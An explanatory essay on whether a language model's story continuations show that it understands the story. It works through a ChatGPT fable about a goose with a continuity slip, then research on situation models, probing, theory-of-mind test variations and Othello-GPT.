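# Whether a language model's understanding of a story can be inferred from how it continues the text

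## How a language model continues a story, and one continuation that went wrong

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and repeating. Given the start of a story, it produces a continuation, which may fit what has already happened or contradict it. Whether the continuation shows that the program has followed the story, or has only been stringing plausible words together, is less clear than readers may think. A very short story about a goose shows the difficulty.

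In December 2022 a writer who posts as Marcello asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's newly released chatbot, for a story in which a goose "tries and fails to prevent the end of the world". Marcello's *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2023), a Facebook post that Marcello later reposted on the forum LessWrong, includes the full story. In the story, a curious goose named Harold overhears the older geese speaking of a great darkness that will wipe out all life, and he flies for days to find its source and stop it. He meets the darkness at the edge of the world and loses: it "consumed him and the world came to an end."

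The continuation ends with a two-sentence paragraph in which Harold stays brave in defeat, and his bravery and determination "will always be remembered by those who heard his story." But the world has just ended, so nobody is left who could have heard his story or remember it.

Marcello attributed the mistake to a lack of board vision, a chess term for the ability to picture where everything stands and how a move would change it. In Marcello's view, a large language model's sentences are "hollow words which aren't backed by any picture of the world", except when the model can borrow a picture from patterns in its training text. Here it borrowed the wrong pattern. In stories, people remember heroes who fall at the end, so the model wrote that people remember Harold, although everyone who could remember him was gone. Marcello thought the training text would offer little to correct this, because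 the end of the world is the one event writers can always assume hasn't happened yet, and stories in which it does happen rarely dwell on the absence of anyone to notice. Marcello admitted needing a second look to spot the problem.

The chess comparison was more than a figure of speech. Marcello had given ChatGPT the names of two famous players and the first moves of a game, and let it write out the rest. The opening looked fairly normal. On move 10 Black left a bishop where a pawn could take it, both sides ignored the bishop for several moves, and on move 14 Black made an illegal move. (A commenter later cited a test in which another model from the same GPT-3.5 family made about five illegal moves in 8,205, so the weakness wasn't one that every such model shared.)

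Another commenter gave the story back to ChatGPT, said that the last paragraph contained a subtle continuity error, and asked what the error was. ChatGPT correctly answered that the last paragraph implies that living beings remain to remember Harold, which contradicts the earlier statement that the darkness would wipe out "all life". Oddly, it cited the older geese's prophecy from the second paragraph rather than the sentence in which the world actually ends. The commenter still thought the answer flatly contradicted Marcello's claim that a language model alone can't really grasp the end of the world.

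Not everyone in the thread agreed. One commenter pointed out that the prompt had revealed that there was an error and which paragraph contained it, and that ChatGPT would also invent an error in a story that had none if someone asked for one. It is therefore unclear how much naming the error proves. The commenter added that a program whose main job is writing ought to avoid the mistake, and that a person who kept making it without heavy prompting wouldn't be considered to have grasped the idea. Perhaps a model either has board vision or lacks it, in which case training bigger models wouldn't necessarily supply it. Someone else asked how Marcello could be confident that a cleverer prompt wouldn't bring out excellent board vision in the same system.

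Another objection was that ChatGPT had made no mistake. Marcello had anticipated the argument that "those who heard his story" could be us, outside the fiction, and replied that the story would then have turned to address its audience without any signal such as "dear reader". A commenter answered that fables, myths and fairy tales do this all the time, often closing with a moral for the listener, and that a request for a story about a goose who fails to save the world should be expected to produce something like a fable. On this reading, it would be stranger if ChatGPT had written as though the reader had died along with Harold.

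All of these people based their arguments on the same two hundred or so words. To evaluate those arguments, readers need to know something about how the words were produced.

### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so Harold's story is about 270 tokens long. ChatGPT produced them one at a time, in order.

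At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a version simplified to four candidate words, "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program then picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. If it picks "all", the model computes new probabilities from the longer phrase, and "the" now has a probability of .77. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

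The model's own output therefore becomes part of its input. By the last paragraph, ChatGPT was continuing five paragraphs of its own, and it could not go back and revise them. Once the words "will always be remembered by" are in the text, the sentence grammatically needs someone to do the remembering. This is one way a model could write a line that conflicts with something it represents.

A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the same four words, the most likely word has a probability of .44 at temperature 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Its probability rises to .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1, and falls to .27 at 10, close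 to an even split four ways. Always picking the most likely word would produce the same text every time for the same input, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample.

The story that Marcello published is thus one of a vast number that the same prompt could have produced. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed sensitivity to repeated attempts at the same prompt among the system's limitations. Another attempt might have stopped at the darkness, or had Harold's siblings weeping for him in a world that no longer existed. Nobody in the thread reported asking for the story twenty times and counting the endings with survivors. Suppose that one model would put survivors into the ending in 1 story out of 20, and a second model in 19 out of 20. Either could have written Harold's last paragraph, and a reader couldn't tell from that paragraph alone which one did.

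### Base models and chat models

In the first stage of training, developers have the network predict the next token across billions of tokens of ordinary text, much of it from the web. After each miss, they adjust its weights, which are numbers inside the network. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. Given Marcello's request, a base model might well produce a second request, as though the first had come from a list of creative writing exercises.

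A chat model is a base model with further training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in three stages. The model trains first on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one, and then on problems with a clear right answer, which train it to reason. ChatGPT was an early chat model. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then made the model more likely to give the sort of reply that ranked well.

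A base model's probabilities are estimates of how a text of this kind would continue. A chat model's probabilities also reflect the preferences of the people who ranked its replies, and OpenAI noted that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This makes Harold's ending harder to interpret, because the consoling last paragraph may be partly a result of what the trainers preferred.

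Many current chat models also write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's reasoning models leave this reasoning out of the visible reply. Anthropic keeps reasoning always on for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models now available, and the model determines how much of it to do. Anthropic also tells developers to leave the temperature unset, and its system rejects requests that supply the start of the model's reply. So a researcher can't give this model five paragraphs about Harold as its own unfinished answer and see how it continues.

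Some commenters under Marcello's post had asked for a scratch space where the program could keep track of the situation, or for several rounds of editing with instructions about which errors to look for. The ChatGPT of 2022 had neither, so its first draft was its answer. A reasoning model may draft an ending, find the problem and replace the line before anyone sees it. Its finished story is then evidence about the whole process, and weaker evidence of what the model would have written without revising.

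### Layers and activations

The network is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. Some parts of a layer work on one token's list by itself. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, explain that other parts, the attention heads, move information from one token's list into another's. Information about "the world came to an end" could reach the computation at "remembered by" in this way. The model computes its scores for the next token from the numbers at the top of the stack. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They change with every text, whereas the weights stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt alters only the context and the activations, so ChatGPT's weights were the same after Harold's story as before it. If the model had any record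 that this particular world was over and empty, beyond the words themselves, it was in the activations, and Marcello could see only the text.

### The question in exact form

The dispute over Harold is about how much more or less likely this continuation makes it that the model represented the end of the world. To answer that, we compare the probability that a model would write survivors into the last paragraph if it represented that nobody had survived with the probability that it would do so if it didn't represent this. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the line is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the line counts against the representation.

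Suppose that models which represent the fact write such a line in 30 stories out of 100, and models which don't represent it write one in 60 out of 100. The ratio is one half, so someone who began at even odds that ChatGPT represented the end of Harold's world should move to odds of one to two, or a probability of one in three, after reading such a line. That is a meaningful change, but it is far from establishing that ChatGPT wrote the line without representing the fact.

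Marcello's argument needs a ratio well below that. If the fable objection holds, the ratio is close to 1, because a model following the genre would address its audience whether or not it had kept track of who was still alive. ChatGPT's correct answer about the continuity error is a separate observation with its own likelihood ratio.

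## What it would be to understand a story's implications

No sentence in Harold's story reads "nobody was left alive", but a reader who has followed the story can work it out. It is an implication: something that must be true in the story, or very probably is, although the text doesn't state it. The story has implications of several kinds:

- Physical state: the darkness wipes out all life, so Harold's siblings are dead.
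- Location and possession: Harold flew for days before he met the darkness, so he died a long way from the pond. If he had been wearing his brother's scarf, the scarf would have been at the edge of the world too.
- Cause: Harold left because he had overheard the older geese. If he had slept through their conversation, he would presumably have been at home when the darkness came.
- Belief: Harold set out to stop the darkness, so he thought that he might be able to, and he was wrong.
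- Hints from the author: the older geese talk about the end of the world and, as far as we can tell, do nothing about it. A reader may conclude that they have given up, though this is far from certain.

Psychologists have a similar list. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, by Zwaan, Langston and Graesser, describes an event-indexing model in which readers connect the events of a story in memory by time, space, protagonist, cause and intention.

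A reader can manage some of these and not others. Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, gave 192 Dutch schoolchildren short passages, some containing a contradiction about emotion, cause, time or space. In one passage, Steve gets an F on an English test he studied hard for, then is very happy and can't wait to tell his parents. When the contradictory sentence came straight after the fact it contradicted, the children slowed down for emotion and cause but not for time or space. With four other sentences in between, they slowed down only for emotion. A language model may be just as uneven, so we learn little about whether it keeps track of where characters are by testing whether it keeps track of which ones are alive.

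### Entailment, expectation and genre

Some implications are entailments, which must be true if what the text states is true. For example, if all life has gone, nobody in Harold's world remembers him. To see this, a reader needs to know that only the living can remember, but doesn't need to know how stories usually go.

The expectations a story raises are weaker than its implications. Someone who read the first four paragraphs without seeing Marcello's prompt would probably expect Harold to win, since plucky animals in stories usually do. His defeat is surprising, but it doesn't contradict anything in those paragraphs.

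Genre concerns what stories of a certain type usually contain, whatever happened in this one. Harold's last paragraph fits the custom of remembering fallen heroes but contradicts the entailment (unless "those who heard his story" are readers outside it). If Harold had died and the world had survived, the line would have fit both. A program that had learned only how hero stories end could then have written it as easily as one that had kept track of the survivors, so the line would not have helped us tell them apart.

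### Situation models

Marcello's "board vision" has an older counterpart in research on reading, the situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe situation models as "integrated mental representations of a described state of affairs". A situation model of a story is the reader's running representation of who and what is in it, where they are, and what has happened to them. Until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought that understanding a text meant mentally representing the text itself. In separate books published in 1983, Johnson-Laird and van Dijk and Kintsch argued that readers also represent the situation the text describes.

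In 1972, Bransford, Barclay and Franks had people listen to a sentence in which three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam "beneath them". Later, these people often thought they had heard "beneath it". People who heard that the turtles were beside the log rarely made the same mistake. The change in wording is identical in both cases, but a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, so the two versions describe the same scene. When the turtles are beside the log, the two versions describe different scenes. The listeners seem to have stored the scene and not just the words.

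Links between neighbouring sentences are not enough for a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a text about a fishmonger named Anders, which moves from a fight to his cousin in prison, then to his wife, her lost bathing cap and her double-parked car. Each sentence connects to the previous one, but together they don't describe a situation. Marcello accused ChatGPT of producing roughly this kind of text, although Harold's story is much more coherent.

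Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish a situation model from a schema, which represents a type of situation. A restaurant schema covers what usually happens when people eat out, while a situation model covers one lunch at one restaurant. Readers use schemas as building blocks for situation models. In Harold's case, the schema is that people remember fallen heroes, and the situation model should contain a world with nobody in it. Marcello concluded that ChatGPT had something like the schema but nothing like the situation model. ChatGPT may also have had both, with the schema having more influence on the last paragraph.

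The concept has lasted. Researchers now apply it to films, comics and events in everyday life, according to the review *From Words to Worlds*.

### How well people keep track

Readers register some contradictions at once. In the best-known experiment, by Albrecht and O'Brien in 1993, people read that Mary was a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, that she ordered a cheeseburger and fries. They took longer over the order than readers whose version of the story had no such conflict. This happened even when the order made sense next to the sentences around it, and de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, take it as a sign that readers keep checking new sentences against the story as a whole. (Mary's order is a weaker test than Harold's ending. People do give up vegetarianism, so the order breaks a strong expectation and not an entailment.)

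A reader who slows down at a contradiction has not necessarily noticed it. In *Text validation* (2023), Singer and colleagues confirmed that readers slow down at contradictions like this one. In a second experiment, people who had to judge whether the sentences were consistent overlooked almost half of the contradictions.

In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) repeated the judging task with 180 people and 20 short stories, each in two versions that differed by a single word. In one story, two friends in a park watch some men playing either chess or a card game, and later one of the friends wants to go back to the chess game. People caught 57% of the contradictions. They also wrongly reported an inconsistency in 4 or 5% of the corresponding sentences in the consistent versions. For about 70% of the contradictory stories, they could later pick out the detail they had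 read first, such as the card game, so forgetting probably doesn't explain all the misses.

One explanation, which Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue for in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, is that people build representations that are only good enough for the task at hand. Asked how many of each type of animal Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people say that Mary bathed the baby, which is not what the sentence means. Most people also see nothing wrong with the question "Where should the authorities bury the survivors?" The slip about Harold is very similar. Burials fit a disaster, just as remembrance fits a fallen hero, so the reader has to stop and check who is alive to notice the mistake.

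Researchers still dispute the extent of this. Ferreira and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2002, in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) started from 531 works that cite that paper, found that only 21 directly tested its claims on healthy adults, and considered the evidence mixed.

Marcello, who needed a second look to see the slip, suspected in *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* that people have less board vision when they are angry or distracted. So a person can generally understand stories well and still not notice that nobody is left to remember Harold. But all of these experiments are about reading, so they don't measure how often a person would write such a line.

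### When an internal state represents a fact

Psychologists have to infer situation models from memory and reading times. Researchers who have a language model's weights can look at its activations directly, but they still need to decide what would make a pattern of activations represent, say, the fact that nobody in the story is alive.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding divides a network into an earlier part, which turns the text into activations, and a later part, which turns those activations into an output. Harding suggests that the activations represent a property of the text if they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

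Information has an exact meaning here. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose that everyone is dead at the end of half the stories in a set. Before we look at the activations, our uncertainty about any one story is 1 bit. If the activations let us classify both kinds of story correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether anyone is alive at the end.

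Almost everything correlates with something, so carrying information about a thing is not enough to represent it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory where it was printed. The map's owner uses only the information about the streets to find the way, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

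Representation differs from information in that it can be wrong, whereas information is always true (*Is there a future for AI without representation?*, 2025). Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate the difference with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system carries just as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. Measuring that information can't show that the wearer is mistaken about location, so we have to look at what the wearer does with it.

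Because a model can represent a story incorrectly, Harold's last paragraph has more than one possible explanation. ChatGPT may have had no internal state that represented who was alive. It may have had one that wrongly indicated there were survivors, which its later layers then used. Or the state may have been right, and ChatGPT may have written the usual ending for a hero anyway.

Yetman's own conditions don't include the possibility of error. They require that the state carries information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances), and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. In a case like Harold's, a model that wrote survivors into its endings exactly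 when nobody had survived would get every story wrong, but could do so only by representing who was alive.

### Four signs

These conditions suggest four signs that a researcher can look for. If the model's activations carry information in a simple enough form, a separate program should be able to read it. If the model uses the information, altering those activations should change the output. The information should also affect the probabilities that the model gives to later text and its answers to questions, both of which a researcher can check without examining the activations.

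| Sign | What the researcher does | What would count for Harold's story |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changes one fact in the story and compares the probabilities of later text | Mourners are less probable when the world ends than when it survives |
| Report | Asks the model about the implication | The model answers that nobody is alive at the end |
| Decodability | Trains a probe, which is a small classifier, on the activations | The probe can tell new stories with survivors from new stories without them |
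| Use | Alters the activations that carry the implication | Switching them from "nobody alive" to "somebody alive" makes mourners more probable |

The table has no separate row for the possibility of error because the test for use covers it. If a researcher can put a wrong fact into the activations and the model then writes as though that fact were true, the model can misrepresent the story.

None of the signs guarantees the others. A crude program could make the word "remembered" less probable whenever "came to an end" appears in the previous paragraph. It would show sensitivity on Harold's story, but it would do the same after "the winter came to an end". It couldn't answer any questions, and nothing inside it would represent who was alive. The readers in *Text validation* slowed down at contradictions that many people failed to report, though the two results came from separate experiments.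 De Langis and colleagues found a similar gap between sensitivity and report in language models.

A system could also report a story's implications correctly without showing the other signs of understanding. A program that answers "nobody" whenever someone asks who survived would be right about Harold's story but wrong about most others. ChatGPT's correct answer to the commenter raises a similar worry, because the commenter had told it that the last paragraph contained an error.

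Baker and colleagues point out that a state could contain highly relevant, easily decoded information and still have no effect on what the system does. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls probing's reliance on information instead of use a general problem for the method. The problem is particularly clear with stories. Harold's story contains the words "the world came to an end", so it would be surprising if the activations held no trace of them, whether or not the model used it.

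A system can use information that a simple probe can't decode. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about what a person is looking at, and the rest of the visual system depends on them. If we replaced the signals that a cat produces with those that a dog produces, the person would presumably see a dog. But a simple linear probe can't read "cat" from the retina's signals, because the brain has to process them much further before the information is in that form. So when a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe is too simple to decode.

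### Is understanding all or nothing?

A model might show all four signs for who is alive and none of them for who believes what. Someone who treats understanding as all or nothing has to decide whether that model understands stories. The commenter under Marcello's post leaned towards the all-or-nothing view of board vision, partly because of how ChatGPT handles illegal chess moves. The commenter said that when you ask ChatGPT to find an illegal move well after the opening in a game record, it basically never finds the move and never correctly explains what is wrong.

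Research on people fits better with the view that understanding comes in degrees than with the view that it is all or nothing. Adults who can obviously follow a story caught 57% of contradictions in one experiment, and children kept track of feelings but not of places. Understanding also depends on knowledge of the subject. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little about it recalled 42%. It would be strange to say that only one group understood the text.

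A narrower version of the all-or-nothing view may still be right. Whether a particular internal state represents a particular fact could have a fairly definite answer, even if how many facts a model represents, and how reliably, are matters of degree. Yetman argues for a conclusion of this form, that representations partly drive language models' behaviour, and leaves open whether this amounts to understanding.

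Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which understands the questions people ask it. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. The example is good, but the conclusion is too strong. If systems without a capacity fail more often than systems with it, each failure is at least weak evidence that the capacity is missing. Cappelen and Dever also deny that research on a model's internal mechanisms can help us discover its mental states. If they are right, decodability and use can't settle whether ChatGPT understands anything, though they could still help to explain why it wrote what it did.

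Another option is to drop the word "understanding". Suppose researchers had measured how often a model shows each of the four signs for each kind of implication. Someone could reasonably say that nothing was left to find out, and that any further argument about whether the model "really" understands would be about vocabulary. Baker and colleagues treat "representation" similarly, describing several concepts of it that suit different research projects without trying to choose between them.

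The best reason to keep the word "understand" is that we use it to make predictions. If you say that a friend understood Harold's story, you expect the friend to cope with new questions, such as whether the other geese could have held a funeral. Yetman defends talk of representations on similar grounds, arguing that supposing a squirrel represents where a bird feeder is explains how it keeps getting there more simply than a separate physical explanation for every route. Four measurements on one set of stories don't include a prediction about new questions. The prediction may also be false for any particular model, as ChatGPT's slip and its later correct answer suggest.

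## What a good continuation shows

Suppose that ChatGPT had ended Harold's story with a silence that nobody was left to hear. Marcello would have had no mistake to post about, and a reader might well have concluded that the program had grasped that the world was over. That conclusion rests on two premises:

- The continuation fits an implication of the story.
- A model can fit the implication only by representing it.

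We can infer that a model represents an implication of a story if its continuation fits that implication and it could not have written a fitting continuation without representing it. Readers can usually check whether the continuation fits. The second condition is much harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about it.

### The murderer's name

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that as a network gets better at predicting the next word in a text, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. He was speaking with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, a day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). His well-known example, given in full in Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and plenty of clues. On the last page the detective gathers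 everyone and promises to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Huang added that picking out the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and their intentions.

Sutskever was talking about a trend over enormous amounts of text. In this view, text is "a projection of the world", and a network that predicts it well enough has to learn something about whatever produced it. This is more plausible than any claim about a single book. If a program named the murderer in nearly every new mystery we gave it, we would struggle to explain this without supposing that it followed the clues, whereas a single correct name would be much easier to explain in other ways.

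A reader can use more than the clues to guess the culprit. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) distinguishes a detective, whose beliefs depend only on the clues, from a reader, whose beliefs depend on the whole text so far. The reader also sees the order in which the characters appear, and may know the author's habits, such as a preference for culprits of one gender. Mysteries tend to cast suspicion on an innocent character before revealing the truth, so a reader who knows the genre can rule out the prime suspect without weighing any evidence. In some bad mysteries, the solution comes from a fingerprint or camera recording that turns up at the last minute, so anyone who names the culprit earlier can't have worked it out from the clues.

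People who can write a good mystery can usually explain it, so it is natural to infer understanding from good writing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) argues that generative models differ from people because they are trained directly to produce expert-like output, so their ability to produce it can exceed their ability to understand it. In the paper's experiments, models sometimes beat people at generating text or images but consistently fell short of them on measures of understanding.

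If this is right, a good continuation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. But a model can also fail to explain something because it is bad at answering questions. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, found that small base models usually preferred a continuation with an object in the right place, but did no better than chance when asked where the object was. So a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model lacked understanding when it wrote a good continuation.

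### How far a good continuation should move us

Taken strictly, the claim that only a model that represents an implication can fit it is false, since a program could produce the right words by luck. A good continuation therefore has a likelihood ratio, just as Harold's last paragraph did, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how far it should move us:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(continuation | represents) / P(continuation | doesn't represent)

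A good continuation can be very weak evidence that a model understands the story. Suppose that in a version where Harold dies but the world survives, the model writes that the other geese never forgot him. This ending fits, but stories so often end that way that a model could write it without tracking who is alive. With invented numbers, if a model that tracks who is alive would write it 95% of the time and a model that doesn't would write it 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95/75, or about 1.27. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the model tracks who is alive should now think it about 56% likely.

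The same goes for an ending that leaves the subject out. If the story stops when the darkness reaches Harold, it contradicts nothing, but a model with no record of who was alive could have produced the same ending.

### Right endings without the story

A model's training data may include the book itself, or a review or plot summary that gives away the ending. Underwood ran into this problem in *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?*, after giving GPT-3.5 novels about 900 words at a time and asking it to predict what would happen next. Many of the novels were probably in its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI has a list of which ones. Underwood describes a test that Chang and colleagues at Berkeley devised in 2023 to find out which books a model has memorised. They removed characters' names from passages and asked the model to fill them in, and GPT-4 could do this for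 many books.

Chang and colleagues' task is almost the same as Sutskever's. In both, a model reads part of a novel and supplies a missing name, but Chang and colleagues treat a correct answer as a sign of memory, while Sutskever treats it as a sign of understanding. The supposed difference is that the whole novel contains enough information to work out the name. But if the model has memorised the novel, we can't tell whether it used that information.

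Remembering a book may help a model predict its events less than one might expect. Underwood checked 25 novels and found no sign that GPT-3.5 predicted events better in the books whose characters' names it could fill in, although 25 novels are too few to settle the question.

Some correct endings are also easy to identify without the story. In the Story Cloze Test, a program reads four sentences and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, while in the wrong one he is happy about being rejected. To guard against giveaways, the test's designers had the same person write both endings for each story, so that a program couldn't tell them apart by author, and nine simple methods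 scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, without the first four sentences of each story. It used only the length of each ending and short runs of words and letters. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, where guessing would get 50% and people got 100%. The best system at the time, which did use the full stories, scored only 2.3 points higher. People write differently when asked for a wrong ending. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and exclamation marks, and used more negative words such as "hates".

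We can now replace the invented numbers with these figures. Suppose a system is equally likely to follow the stories as well as people do or to work like this classifier. One right choice has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.724, or about 1.4, which raises the probability that it follows the stories to 58%. Ten right choices out of ten would raise the odds to about 25 to 1, if the classifier's mistakes are independent. A long run of successes can therefore be good evidence even when a single success isn't, provided that the shortcut would have failed at least once in the run.

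Sometimes a model that hasn't kept track of a story would still almost always continue it correctly, because ordinary knowledge of the world agrees with the story. If Harold's sister, a goose, dives into the pond and the model later mentions her wet feathers, it may have kept track of the dive, or it may have guessed, since geese on ponds are usually wet. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows tall, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since a column is rarely full.

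Vafa and colleagues draw the general lesson that two different positions can allow exactly the same next moves, and that we can tell them apart only by following the game until a move is legal in one and illegal in the other. The same is true of stories. A sentence about the wind on the water can follow whether only Harold has died or everyone has, but a sentence in which somebody weeps for him can follow only if someone has survived.

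Writing about things that have no usual place can weaken the default. Drożdż and Heilbron used invented objects, such as a "kel", and models kept track of them about as well as they kept track of keys.

### Familiar plots with one fact changed

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%, but we would rightly suspect that it had memorised a table. Under Bayes' rule, only the hard question helps us tell whether the machine uses a memorised table or a real method of multiplication. Either would produce correct answers to the easy questions, so each of those answers has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the product of all 100 ratios is still about 1.

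Ullman was responding to Michal Kosinski, who had reported that GPT-3.5 could handle false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. Kosinski prompted the model with "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

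Ullman changed one fact at a time in Kosinski's story. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was made of clear plastic, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the misleading label herself. A model that gave the same answer regardless of what Sam could see or read would also have got the original story right, so success on that story was weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was tracking her beliefs.

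With the clear bag and the words "She loves eating", however, the model correctly preferred "popcorn", at 58% to 36% for "chocolate". Ullman had first reported the opposite, then traced the mistake to an extra space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) suggests that models often fail on the clear bag because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to a review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, stating such facts outright removed many of the errors. That would make the failure more about understanding transparency than about understanding belief. It doesn't obviously explain why models expect Sam to be fooled by a label she wrote herself.

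Keller and Eisenmann also report that GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tests. Researchers then wrote new tests of reasoning about other people's minds, which a model couldn't have memorised. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every new task, though still above chance. Memorisation had probably inflated the earlier scores, but it didn't account for all of the success.

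GPT-3.5 is now long out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models from 2025 on new stories that followed Ullman's patterns, because newer models might have trained on the originals. Claude with its reasoning turned on got full marks on every pattern except the two in which a character returns to a room where someone has moved an object that is in plain view, either inside a transparent container or on top of something. No model fully passed either of these patterns. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers and none on the other.

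In one of the stories Claude got wrong, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude's summary of its reasoning described this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that Claude recognised a famous plot and gave the usual answer. The experiment had too few stories of each kind to show which explanation is right, and stronger models have come out since.

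Benchmark figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce suggest that models fairly often give the right answer without tracking what characters believe. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, correctly answered 100% of one benchmark's questions about false beliefs but only 36% of its questions about true ones. A model that expects most beliefs in stories to be false will do very well on false-belief questions. If we had seen only those questions, we would have thought that o1-preview tracked beliefs perfectly.

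### Othello boards and Manhattan streets

So far we have inferred what a model represents from what it writes. In small artificial worlds, researchers can compare a network's predictions with its internal representations, because they know exactly what a correct representation would contain.

Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square grid and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening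 moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, the network's predictions changed to match the new board. Later studies support the finding. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler form of the board representation in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout.

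This is the best evidence for Sutskever's side, because learning to predict well led the network to form an internal picture of the board that it was not trained to form. But Othello is unusually demanding. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, and random games have no customary ending that a network could rely on instead. It is hard to see how a network could predict so well without representing something like the board.

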